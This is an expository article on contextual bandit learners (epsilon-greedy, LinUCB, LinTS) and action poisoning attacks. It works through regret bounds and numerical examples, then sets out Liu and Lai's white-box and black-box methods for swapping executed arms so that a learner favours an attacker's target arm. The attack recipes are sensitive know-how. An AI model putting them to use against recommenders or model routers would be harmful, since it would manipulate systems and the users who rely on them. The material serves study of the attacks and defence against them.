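# Epsilon-greedy, LinUCB and LinTS under poisoned actions: how three bandit learners explore and why exploration does not protect them

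## The learning problem and the attack

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a program repeatedly picks one option for the situation in front of it and then sees the reward of that option only. Each option is called an arm, and both "bandit" and "arm" come from slot machines. The usual example is a news site, where the program picks one article from a pool for each visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks on it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treated Yahoo's front page this way, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, use a bandit to decide which language model should answer a query. Each model is an arm, and the reward rises with the quality of the answer and falls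 with its cost.

Epsilon-greedy, LinUCB and LinTS are three standard learners for this problem. They differ mainly in how they decide when to try an arm that does not look best. In an action poisoning attack, an attacker between the learner and its environment swaps the chosen arm for another, and the learner credits the reward to the arm it chose. In simulations, the attack makes all three learners pull an arm the attacker has picked in most rounds, although they hardly ever pull that arm without the attack.

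### One round without an attacker

The problem runs for $T$ rounds, a number called the horizon. In round $t$:

1. The learner observes a context $x_t$, a list of $d$ numbers describing the current situation.
2. The learner pulls one of $K$ arms. Write $I_t$ for that arm.
3. The environment returns a reward $r_t$, and the learner updates its estimate for arm $I_t$.

The context may include a user's profile, and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the day of the week, the season and a coming election as further examples. The learner never sees the rewards the other $K-1$ arms would have given, so it has to explore, sometimes pulling an arm that does not look best in order to learn about it. An arm with a few unlucky early pulls will keep looking bad as long as the learner avoids it.

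LinUCB and LinTS assume that rewards are linear in the context, and the version of epsilon-greedy treated here does too:

$$r_t = \langle x_t, \theta_{I_t}\rangle + \eta_t .$$

Each arm $i$ has a fixed vector $\theta_i$ that the learner does not know. The expected reward of arm $i$ in context $x_t$ is the inner product $\langle x_t,\theta_i\rangle$, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The noise term $\eta_t$ averages to zero and rarely takes extreme values.

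Each arm has its own vector, so pulling one arm teaches the learner nothing about the others. Researchers call this the disjoint model. In other work, for example *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, all actions share a single unknown vector. The difference matters for an attack because a false reward in the disjoint model corrupts only one arm's estimate.

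Regret measures how well the learner does. If $I_t^*$ is the best arm for context $x_t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\langle x_t,\theta_{I_t^*}\rangle-\langle x_t,\theta_{I_t}\rangle\big),$$

the total expected reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Every learner loses something while it learns, so what counts is how fast the total grows. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$. A learner whose regret equals $\sqrt{T}$, for example, has lost 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so its average loss per round has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues treat an average loss that goes to zero as the bare minimum for a bandit algorithm.

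### What the learner stores about each arm

The learner estimates $\theta_i$ by regularised least squares, also called ridge regression. For each arm it keeps a matrix $V_i$ and a vector $b_i$:

$$V_i=\lambda I+\sum x_s x_s^{\top},\qquad b_i=\sum r_s x_s,\qquad \hat\theta_i=V_i^{-1}b_i .$$

Both sums run over the past rounds $s$ in which the learner chose arm $i$, and $I$ without a subscript is the identity matrix. The estimate $\hat\theta_i$ is the vector that minimizes the squared error on the recorded rewards plus $\lambda$ times its own squared length. The constant $\lambda$ is positive and usually small (Li and colleagues set it to 1). It makes the formula usable before any data arrives and pulls early estimates towards zero.

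$V_i$ is a tally of the data behind the estimate, kept separately for each direction a context can point in. Suppose contexts have two features, $\lambda$ is 1, and the learner has pulled arm $i$ a hundred times, always for the context $(1,0)$. Then $V_i$ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The quantity

$$\sqrt{x^{\top}V_i^{-1}x}$$

comes to about 0.1 for the context $(1,0)$ and to 1 for the context $(0,1)$: plenty of evidence about the first kind of visitor and none about the second. Multiplied by a suitable factor, this quantity is the confidence width, the margin of uncertainty that the learner attaches to arm $i$ in context $x$.

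A theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues justifies the margin. It shows that with high probability the true vector lies inside an ellipsoid centred on the estimate, with $V_i$ setting its shape. The theorem assumes that every recorded reward is the inner product of the context and that vector, plus zero-mean noise. $V_i$ cannot reveal a breach of this assumption because it contains no rewards. It grows by the same amount whether the reward came from arm $i$ or from somewhere else.

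*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a query router built for commercial use that keeps these same records, with one matrix and one vector for each of ten language models. Each context consists of 424 numbers. When the router learns during deployment, it updates only the matrix and vector for the model it selected.

### Swapping the arm

Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, introduced the attack for bandits without contexts. Three years later they carried it over to the disjoint linear model: Liu and Lai (2023), in *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, is the main source for everything that concerns the three learners here. An attacked round goes like this:

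1. The learner observes $x_t$ and chooses arm $I_t$, the chosen arm.
2. The attacker sees the context and the choice, and either lets the choice through or replaces it with another arm. Whichever arm reaches the environment is the executed arm, $I_t^0$.
3. The environment returns a reward for the executed arm in context $x_t$.
4. The learner and the attacker both see the reward. The learner, unaware of the swap, adds it to the record of the chosen arm.

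Such an attack is possible because large systems spread the work over many machines. One part picks the arm, another collects the reward, and a third updates the estimates. An intruder on the network could intercept and change the messages between them. Liu and Lai give the example of a restaurant that tampers with a recommendation system to get itself shown more often.

In that example, the restaurant is the target arm, the one the attacker wants the learner to pull. Attack cost is the number of rounds in which the executed arm differs from the chosen arm, however good or bad the two arms are. The attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target arm in all but a sublinear number of rounds and the attack cost is also sublinear. The average attack cost per round of a successful attack therefore approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The attacker has no reason to interfere when the learner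 chooses the target arm, so the attack cost need never exceed the number of rounds in which the learner chooses another arm.

The attacker can only change which of the $K$ real arms produces the reward, so the rewards the learner records for an attacked arm cannot have a mean below that of the worst arm in that context. Liu and Lai therefore assume in their proofs that the target arm is never the worst.

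Liu and Lai distinguish two attackers by what each knows. A white-box attacker knows $\theta_i$ for every arm, and hence every expected reward in every context. A black-box attacker has to estimate these rewards from the contexts, choices and rewards it observes, and does not know which algorithm the learner runs. It does start with a lower bound on the gap between the target arm's mean reward and the worst arm's, as a fraction of the target's mean. The black-box attacker still has better information than the learner, because it knows which arm was executed. It can assign each reward to the right arm, while the learner assigns the reward to the arm it chose and gets averages that no longer estimate the true means. Liu and Lai attribute the attack's chance of success to this information gap. Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) use "white-box" differently in *Adversarial Attacks on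 Linear Contextual Bandits*, for an attacker who can work out which arm the learner would pull.

Other attacks alter the reward or the context instead of the action. In reward poisoning, the chosen arm is executed as intended, but the attacker changes the reward before the learner receives it. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, measure the attack cost as the sum of the absolute changes. In context poisoning, the attacker changes the context before the learner chooses, while the true context still determines the reward. Garcelon and colleagues measure the cost of this attack as the sum of the lengths of the changes. A cost of 1,000 therefore means 1,000 rounds with swapped actions in action poisoning, but 1,000 units of altered reward in reward poisoning, so two attacks whose costs grow at the same rate in $T$ are not equally demanding in practice.

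Whether an attacker could realistically have access to every round depends on the system. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object to assuming such access when the attacker poisons rewards. On a restaurant platform, nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers, but anyone can open fake accounts. Their attacker therefore adds false records, and they measure its effort partly by the number of records added. The objection also applies to action poisoning, because the attacker must see every choice and be able to replace any of them. It is weaker where an intruder already controls the link that carries the decisions.

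### Three arms and one attacked round

A small example makes the bookkeeping visible. Let the context be the same in every round, a single feature equal to 1, so that $\theta_i$ is just the mean reward of arm $i$. There are three arms:

| Arm | Mean reward | Regret per pull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 0.9 | 0 |
| Target | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With no noise and $\lambda = 1$, $V_i$ is the number $n+1$ after $n$ pulls of an arm, and the estimate is the sum of the recorded rewards divided by $n+1$. If the learner has pulled each arm nine times with no interference, its estimates are 0.81, 0.54 and 0.18. These are in the right order, though all are a little low because of $\lambda$.

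The tenth time the learner chooses the best arm, the attacker replaces it with the worst. The environment returns a reward of 0.2, which the learner records under the best arm.

| Record of the best arm | Before the round | After an honest round | After the attacked round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of recorded rewards | 8.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| $V_i$ | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Estimate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

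The attack cost is 1. The record of the worst arm has not changed, although that arm produced the reward. $V_i$ has risen to 11 in both cases, so the learner's uncertainty about the best arm has shrunk as much as it would have without the attack, but the estimate is now further from the truth.

Under the definition of regret above, this round adds nothing to the total because the learner chose the best arm, even though the user got the worst one. Liu and Lai (2020) count the reward actually received, which would make the loss 0.7. In this example, the two definitions differ by at most 0.7 per attacked round, so if the share of attacked rounds tends to zero, regret is sublinear under both or neither. A successful attack makes it linear under both, because the learner chooses the target arm in nearly every round and loses 0.3 each time.

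After eight attacked rounds in a row, a learner that always pulled the arm with the highest estimate would estimate the best arm at 0.539, just under the target's 0.54. It would then pull the target arm without any further swaps.

Bad luck can also trap such a learner, and exploration is the standard remedy. Li and colleagues explain that epsilon-greedy tries every arm infinitely often in the long run, so every estimate converges to the true mean. But this is guaranteed only if each reward recorded under an arm came from that arm. An attacker has another chance to swap in a different arm each time the learner picks the best one. This raises the question of whether a learner that keeps exploring can ever discover that its feedback is false.

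## How each learner explores, and why it rarely pulls a poor arm

Epsilon-greedy, LinUCB and LinTS estimate rewards from the same two records for each arm, the matrix $V_i$ and the vector $b_i$. They differ in how they use the estimates to choose an arm. Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random in a small share of rounds. LinUCB adds a margin to each estimate and LinTS adds random noise, both of which are larger for an arm with little data.

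To count how often each learner pulls a poor arm when there is no attack, suppose the target arm is not the best in any context. Liu and Lai give an example with four arms in which one arm is never the best or the worst, so an attacker could choose it as a target. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap, over all contexts, between the best arm's expected reward and the target's. In the three-arm example, $\Delta$ is 0.3. Let $N_T$ be the number of rounds out of $T$ in which the learner pulls the target.

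### Epsilon-greedy

In round $t$, the learner

1. computes the estimated reward $\langle x_t,\hat\theta_i\rangle$ of every arm;
2. with probability $1-\varepsilon_t$, pulls the arm with the highest estimate;
3. with probability $\varepsilon_t$, pulls an arm drawn uniformly from all $K$.

Epsilon-greedy is older than contextual bandits, and Li and colleagues call its exploration "unguided". A random pull is as likely to go to an arm that has done badly over thousands of pulls as to one with hardly any data.

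The target gets pulled either because the random draw lands on it or because it looks best by mistake. Hence

$$\Pr(I_t=\text{target})\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_t}{K}+\Pr(\text{target's estimate}\ge\text{best arm's estimate}),$$

and summing over the rounds gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N_T]\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t+\text{expected number of mistakes}.$$

Mistakes quickly become rare as the learner collects more data. For the target to look at least as good as the best arm, either its estimate must be too high by at least half the gap or the best arm's must be too low by at least half the gap. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) shows that, for arms without contexts and rewards between 0 and 1, the chance of such an error in an arm's average after $n$ pulls is at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. With a gap of $\Delta = 0.3$, that is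 1.1% after 100 pulls and about 0.01% after 200. The random rounds ensure that every arm keeps being pulled, however low its estimate, and by round $t$ they have given each arm about $(\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t)/K$ pulls.

With contexts, the learner also has to try each arm on different kinds of visitor. Bento, Ioannidis and colleagues (2012), in *A Time and Space Efficient Algorithm for Contextual Linear Bandits*, point out that a learner trying to keep its regret low mostly pulls an arm in contexts where that arm is best, and so learns little about it in other contexts. Random pulls do not have this bias, so their version of epsilon-greedy fits its estimates only to the rewards from random rounds.

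The remaining choice is the schedule for $\varepsilon_t$. For three arms, the expected number of random pulls of the target is:

| Schedule | $T=10^4$ | $T=10^6$ | $T=10^8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\varepsilon_t=0.1$ | 333 | 33,333 | 3,333,333 |
| $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$ | 66 | 666 | 6,666 |
| $\varepsilon_t=1/t$ | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| $\varepsilon_t=\min(1,200/t)$ | 327 | 634 | 941 |

With constant epsilon, the target's share of rounds never falls below $\varepsilon/K$, which here is one in thirty. When epsilon decays as $1/\sqrt t$, the number of target pulls grows like $\sqrt T$, and under both versions of $1/t$ decay it grows like $\log T$.

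The row for plain $1/t$ looks better than it is, because five random pulls in a million rounds are too few for the best arm to recover from an unlucky start. The mistakes that the table leaves out could therefore far outnumber everything it counts. Auer and colleagues avoid this by scaling the schedule to the problem. They set $\varepsilon_t=cK/(g^2t)$, capped at 1, where $g$ is a lower bound on the gap between the best and second-best arms and $c$ is a constant, for example a little above 5. The last row of the table uses $c=6$ and $g=0.3$. They prove that the chance of pulling any given poor arm in round $t$ is then at most $c/(g^2t)$ plus terms that vanish faster. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (2020) has a similar result for a schedule $c/t$ whose constant depends on the gap and the horizon. After an initial phase, with high probability, the learner pulls poor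 arms only in its random rounds.

But this requires knowing the gap in advance. In simulations of 100,000 rounds on seven sets of arms, Auer and colleagues found no $c$ that worked reasonably well for all of them. Epsilon-greedy almost always beat its rivals when well tuned, but in most cases its performance deteriorated fast when it was badly tuned.

Schedules that reduce exploration more slowly need less tuning. Chen, Lu and Song (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Online Decision-Making*, study epsilon-greedy with two arms and linear rewards, and show that the estimates converge to the true values if $t\varepsilon_t^2$ grows without limit. The schedule $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt t$ just misses this condition because the product is 1 in every round, but multiplying the schedule by $\log t$ satisfies it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Bento and colleagues explore with probability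 $p/t$, which fails the condition, and still prove regret of order $\log T$ for linear rewards with finitely many contexts and well-separated arms.

Epsilon-greedy with a constant epsilon has linear regret. In the three-arm example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the random rounds alone add an average regret of $0.1\times(0+0.3+0.7)/3\approx0.033$ per round, or about 33,000 over a million rounds, and the average never falls. So this learner fails the minimum requirement for a bandit algorithm, even though it pulls the target arm in only about 3% of rounds.

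If epsilon decreases over time, the guarantee depends on the assumptions about the gaps between arms. Without any such assumption, exploring at rate $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon T$ to the regret. It gives each arm about $\varepsilon T/K$ random pulls, so the estimation error is of order $\sqrt{K/(\varepsilon T)}$, which can add about $\sqrt{KT/\varepsilon}$ to the regret over $T$ rounds. For fixed $K$, the two terms balance at $\varepsilon\approx T^{-1/3}$, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. *Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees* (2022) proves a bound of this order for linear rewards with $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$, provided that the contexts vary in every direction. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives the same rate for contextual epsilon-greedy with any regression method that predicts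 well enough, and describes the rate as suboptimal.

*Kernel $\epsilon$-Greedy for Multi-Armed Bandits with Covariates* (2023) cites a 2022 theorem by Dann and colleagues that epsilon-greedy cannot, in general, achieve regret lower than about $T^{2/3}$. Chen and colleagues get regret of about $\sqrt T\log T$ from the exploration schedule $\log t/\sqrt t$. The two results are compatible because the $T^{2/3}$ limit concerns the hardest problems for a given $T$, while Chen and colleagues fix one well-behaved problem and let $T$ grow.

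### LinUCB

Li and colleagues introduced LinUCB for the Yahoo news problem. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound. In round $t$, the learner

1. computes for every arm the estimate $\langle x_t,\hat\theta_i\rangle$ and the quantity $w_i(x_t)=\sqrt{x_t^\top V_i^{-1}x_t}$;
2. pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\langle x_t,\hat\theta_i\rangle+\beta_i\,w_i(x_t).$$

The learner chooses at random only to break ties. It may choose an arm because the arm's estimate is high or because its margin $\beta_iw_i$ is wide, and pulling the arm narrows the margin. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

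The factor $\beta_i$ controls how much the learner explores. Li and colleagues used a constant, $1+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the margin fails to cover the truth. For $\delta=0.1$ this comes to 2.2. They remarked that the value may be too cautious in some applications and that tuning it could raise the total reward. The formula requires the recorded rewards to be independent of one another given the contexts. But a bandit learner picks its arms on the strength of earlier rewards, so the data it collects are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list the 2010 paper among several that made this mistake, and their own theorem supplies a margin that survives the dependence. In the form that Liu and Lai use for separate arms, it is

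$$\beta_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,S+R\sqrt{2\log\frac{K}{\delta}+d\log\Big(1+\frac{L^2N_i}{\lambda d}\Big)} .$$

$N_i$ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm $i$. $R$ measures the size of the noise, and $S$ and $L$ are upper limits on the lengths of the vectors $\theta_i$ and $x_t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm's true expected reward lies within $\beta_iw_i(x_t)$ of its estimate in every round.

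Suppose that this holds, and that the learner pulls the target in round $t$. Write $\hat\mu$ for estimated and $\mu$ for true expected reward in context $x_t$. The target's total must have been at least the best arm's, so

$$\mu_{\text{target}}+2\beta w_{\text{target}}\;\ge\;\hat\mu_{\text{target}}+\beta w_{\text{target}}\;\ge\;\hat\mu_{\text{best}}+\beta w_{\text{best}}\;\ge\;\mu_{\text{best}} .$$

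The outer inequalities hold because the margins cover the truth, and the middle one is the selection rule. (The two arms have their own values of $\beta$, but only the target's matters for the result.) Comparing the two ends shows that LinUCB pulls the target only if the gap is at most twice the target's margin:

$$\Delta\le 2\beta\,w_{\text{target}}(x_t),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w_{\text{target}}(x_t)^2\ge\frac{\Delta^2}{4\beta^2}.$$

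So each pull of the target uses up a minimum amount of squared width, and the total supply is limited. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, prove the limit by following the determinant of $V_i$. A pull in context $x$ multiplies the determinant by $1+w_i(x)^2$. But the determinant of a $d\times d$ matrix built from $N$ contexts of length at most $L$ cannot exceed $(\lambda+NL^2/d)^d$. Taking logarithms, and assuming $\lambda\ge L^2$ so that no squared width exceeds 1, the squared widths over all pulls of one arm add up to at most $2d\log(1+NL^2/(\lambda d))$. Dividing this by the minimum per pull gives

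$$N_T\;\le\;\frac{8d\beta^2}{\Delta^2}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ now stands for its largest value during the run.

The bound is of order $d\beta^2\log T/\Delta^2$. Because $\beta^2$ can grow like $d\log T$, this is of order $d^2\log^2T/\Delta^2$. The factor $d$ outside $\beta^2$ arises because the width depends on the context, so LinUCB may stop choosing the target for one kind of visitor and still try it again for another.

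In the three-arm example there is one context, and the width after $n$ pulls is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. With $\beta$ fixed at 1 and noise-free rewards, the best arm's total falls towards 0.9 as it is pulled more, but always stays above it. The target's total is 0.908 after five pulls and 0.892 after six, so LinUCB never pulls it a seventh time, however long it runs. The sixth pull comes only after about 14,500 pulls of the best arm. LinUCB pulls the worst arm once.

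When rewards are clicks, $R$ is ½. With $\lambda=S=L=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the condition $\Delta\le2\beta w$ limits LinUCB to at most 342 pulls of the target and 57 of the worst arm, with probability at least 90%. LinUCB stops pulling worse arms sooner, while epsilon-greedy is equally likely to pick either of these arms in its random rounds.

These figures do not depend on $T$, because the margin above depends on how often the learner has pulled the arm and not on the round number. An arm that has fallen behind therefore stays behind as long as the margins hold. For arms without contexts, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that the regret of such a learner stays below a constant with probability $1-\delta$. In the remaining cases, the learner may settle on the wrong arm permanently. The older algorithm UCB1, from Auer and colleagues, avoids this with a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, which slowly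 widens while an arm is not pulled, so the learner keeps returning to that arm. In expectation, UCB1 pulls an arm with gap $\Delta$ at most about $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, or some 1,230 times in a million rounds for the target in the example.

LinUCB's regret guarantee follows from the same inequality. The regret in one round is at most $2\beta w$, where $w$ is the width of the arm pulled. The limit on squared widths, applied to all $K$ arms, then gives total regret of order $d\sqrt{KT}\log T$. For a single vector shared by all actions, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove a bound of order $d\sqrt T\log T$. If there is a gap $\Delta$, they also prove a bound of order $\log^2T/\Delta$ for fixed $d$. Bento and colleagues note that results for the shared vector carry over to separate arms if one stacks the $K$ vectors into a single vector with $Kd$ entries and fills the context with zeros outside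 the chosen arm's block.

The dependence of regret on $T$ cannot be improved much. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) shows that no algorithm for the shared-vector problem can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{Td}$. It also gives an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, SupLinUCB, that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. SupLinUCB is more complicated than LinUCB and uses LinUCB's selection rule as a component.

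### LinTS

LinTS is short for linear Thompson sampling, after an idea that William Thompson published in 1933: pull each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. In round $t$, the learner

1. draws for every arm a random vector $\tilde\theta_i$ from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta_i$ and covariance $v^2V_i^{-1}$;
2. pulls the arm with the highest value of $\langle x_t,\tilde\theta_i\rangle$.

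The algorithm comes from *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012). In their version, all arms share one parameter vector and each arm has its own context, so the learner makes a single draw per round and uses it to score every arm. *Selectively Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes a form in which each arm has its own parameter vector and gets its own draw. Agrawal and Goyal use the normal distribution only to design the algorithm. Their guarantee holds if expected rewards are linear and noise rarely takes extreme values, even if rewards aren't normally distributed.

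In context $x$, LinTS draws arm $i$'s score from a normal distribution with mean $\langle x,\hat\theta_i\rangle$ and standard deviation $v\,w_i(x)$, where $w_i(x)$ is the same width that LinUCB uses. LinUCB adds a fixed multiple of this width to the estimate, while LinTS adds a random multiple that is negative as often as it is positive.

For the learner to pull the target, the target's score must beat every other arm's, including the best arm's. The difference between those two scores is normal too. If $\hat\Delta$ is the best arm's estimated lead, then for separate arms

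$$\Pr(\text{target's score}\ge\text{best arm's})=\Phi(-z)\le\tfrac12e^{-z^2/2},\qquad z=\frac{\hat\Delta}{v\sqrt{w_{\text{target}}^2+w_{\text{best}}^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. As data accumulate, $\hat\Delta$ settles near the true gap and both widths shrink. So $z$ grows and the probability collapses.

Take the three-arm example without noise in the rewards, with $v=0.5$, once the learner has pulled the best arm so often that its score is practically always 0.9. What remains is the chance that the target's score exceeds 0.9:

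| Earlier pulls of the target | Standard deviation of its score | Chance of exceeding 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 0.158 | 1 in 88 |
| 24 | 0.100 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 49 | 0.071 | 1 in 195,000 |
| 99 | 0.050 | 1 in 2 billion |

In the middle of this range, each further pull lengthens the expected wait for the next one by about a fifth. LinTS therefore pulls the target roughly 25 times in the first 10,000 rounds and 50 times in the first million. In general, the number of pulls is of order $v^2\log T/\Delta^2$. Unlike LinUCB with a fixed margin, which can rule the target out, LinTS keeps pulling it, but at ever longer intervals.

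How much the learner explores depends heavily on $v$. Agrawal and Goyal's theorem requires $v=R\sqrt{9d\ln(T/\delta)}$, which is about 6 for clicks, one feature, a million rounds and $\delta=0.1$. With that value, the same calculation gives about 4,000 pulls of the target in a million rounds, compared with 50 at $v=0.5$, but the target is still rare, at 0.4% of rounds.

The calculation assumes that the learner already has plenty of data on the best arm. Early on it may not, and a few bad rewards could push the best arm's estimate below the target's. Agrawal and Goyal's proof handles this by dividing the arms into saturated and unsaturated ones in each round. An arm is saturated if its true gap is large compared with its standard deviation, so that the learner has enough data to tell it from the best arm. The best arm never counts as saturated. While its estimate is uncertain, its score varies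 widely and has at least about a 5% chance of exceeding the arm's true expected reward. Saturated arms hardly ever score that high, so the learner has nearly the same chance of pulling an unsaturated arm. Pulling an unsaturated arm either loses little reward or gives the learner a lot of information.

The regret is then at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ or $d\sqrt{T\log K}$, whichever is smaller, up to further logarithmic factors. These bounds apply when all arms share one parameter vector. If each arm has its own, stacking the vectors replaces $d$ with $Kd$. The first bound is larger than the LinUCB-type bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$. In practice, though, Thompson sampling usually performs much better than upper-confidence-bound methods, according to earlier comparisons reported in *Selectively Contextual Bandits*.

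### Targets that are sometimes the best arm

Any learner with sublinear regret must neglect an arm that is always worse by at least $\Delta$. Each pull of such an arm adds at least $\Delta$ to the regret, so

$$N_T\le\frac{R_T}{\Delta},$$

and if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so does the number of pulls. The derivations for the three learners refine this, but they all depend on the gap. None of these learners avoids an arm in contexts where it is the best choice.

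Learners therefore rarely pull the target only if it is worse than another arm in nearly every context. Suppose a restaurant is the best recommendation for a tenth of a platform's visitors. Without an attack, a learner that works well will recommend it about a tenth of the time, and those recommendations add no regret. For epsilon-greedy with three arms and a constant epsilon of 0.1, the share would be about 12%, with 9% from greedy choices for those visitors and 3% from random pulls. The bounds above then limit only the pulls for the other nine-tenths of visitors. An attacker who wants this restaurant recommended in nearly every round starts with about a tenth of rounds rather than almost none. In Liu and Lai's simulations without an attack, where the target was not the best arm in most contexts, each learner pulled it in less than 2% of rounds.

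Near-ties also weaken the bounds. The LinUCB and LinTS counts contain $1/\Delta^2$, so a target that trails by 0.01 instead of 0.3 could get 900 times as many pulls before the learner drops it. If the contexts vary continuously and the target is best for some visitors, it will usually be barely second-best for others, and no single positive $\Delta$ holds for all of them. The learner may keep pulling the target for those borderline visitors for a very long time. These pulls add almost no regret, which is why the guarantees of order $\sqrt T$ don't require a minimum gap.

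## What has been proved about poisoning actions

A learner with sublinear regret rarely pulls arms that look clearly worse, so an attacker can succeed by making every other arm look worse than the target. Liu and Lai's proofs show how to do this by swapping actions and how many swaps it takes.

### Redirecting to the worst arm

In 2020, Liu and Lai attacked UCB, a learner for arms without contexts. Their version of UCB adds a margin of $3\sigma\sqrt{\log t/N_i}$ to the average reward of arm $i$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $N_i$ counts the learner's pulls of that arm. The attack is trivial if the attacker knows the mean rewards. Whenever the learner chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker executes the worst arm instead. In the three-arm example, the rewards recorded for the best arm then average 0.2, and those for the target average 0.6. Under this attack, any learner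 whose regret grows like $\log T$ will pull the target in all but about $\log T$ rounds.

An attacker who doesn't know the means has to find the worst arm while the attack is running. It lets the first $K$ rounds through, in which UCB tries each arm once. After that, it redirects every non-target choice to the arm with the lowest value of

$$\hat\mu^0_j-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n_j}\log\frac{\pi^2Kn_j^2}{3\delta}},$$

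where $n_j$ is the number of rounds in which arm $j$ was the executed arm and $\hat\mu^0_j$ is the average reward in those rounds. This is UCB turned upside down. The attacker is running a bandit algorithm of its own, with the worst arm as the prize.

The proof first shows that the attacker redirects pulls to an arm that is better than the worst by $D_j$ only while that arm's margin exceeds $D_j/2$, which happens at most $(8\sigma^2/D_j^2)\log(\pi^2KT^2/3\delta)$ times. Nearly all redirected pulls therefore go to the worst arm, and the learner's average for every non-target arm falls towards the worst arm's mean. The learner then chooses a non-target arm only while its margin is large enough to offset the gap between the target and the worst arm, so the attack cost is of order $\log T$.

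If $D$ is that gap, the bound grows at least as fast as $K^2\sigma^2\log T/D^2$. It also grows if another arm is almost as bad as the worst one. That part of the bound is probably loose, because an attacker who confuses two nearly equal arms loses almost nothing.

### Mixing the target with the worst arm

In a contextual bandit, the worst arm may differ from one visitor to the next. If one arm is worst for young visitors and another for old ones, an attacker who always redirects to the worst arm makes the recorded rewards follow whichever of the two arms' reward lines is lower at each age. No single vector $\theta$ describes such rewards, so it is hard to say what LinUCB or LinTS will learn from them.

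Liu and Lai solved this in their 2023 paper by mixing two arms. When the learner chooses the target, the white-box attacker does nothing. When the learner chooses any other arm, the attacker executes the target with probability $q_t$ and the worst arm for the current context with probability $1-q_t$, where

$$q_t=\frac{(1-\alpha)\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{worst}}}{\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{worst}}}$$

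and both means are those for context $x_t$. The average reward is then

$$q_t\,\mu_{\text{target}}+(1-q_t)\,\mu_{\text{worst}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{target}}=\langle x_t,(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{target}}\rangle .$$

The result is again linear in the context. Every non-target arm now behaves as if its vector were $(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{target}}$, a scaled-down version of the target arm's vector.

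In the three-arm example with $\alpha=0.2$, the attacker wants an average of $0.8\times0.6=0.48$. The mixing probability is $(0.48-0.2)/(0.6-0.2)=0.7$, and indeed $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.2=0.48$.

| Arm | True mean | Recorded mean, always redirecting to the worst arm | Recorded mean, mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Target | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.48 |

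Mixing raises the worst arm's record from 0.2 to 0.48, which cuts the target's lead from 0.4 to 0.12. A learner needs about eleven times as much data to detect the smaller lead, so mixing is wasteful when there is only one context. The attacker mixes anyway because an arm that is worst in one context may be the best in another, and the attacker needs a record that makes the arm look inferior in both.

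The fraction $\alpha$ must satisfy $\mu_{\text{worst}}\le(1-2\alpha)\mu_{\text{target}}$ in every context. In the example, the largest allowed $\alpha$ is $1/3$, which makes the apparent reward 0.4, halfway between the rewards of the target and the worst arm. The factor 2 ensures that $q_t\ge 1/2$, and because rewards are positive, $q_t<1-\alpha$. In every attacked round, the target arm is therefore executed with probability at least $1/2$ and the worst arm with probability more than $\alpha$. The black-box attacker needs both arms to have a substantial chance of being executed.

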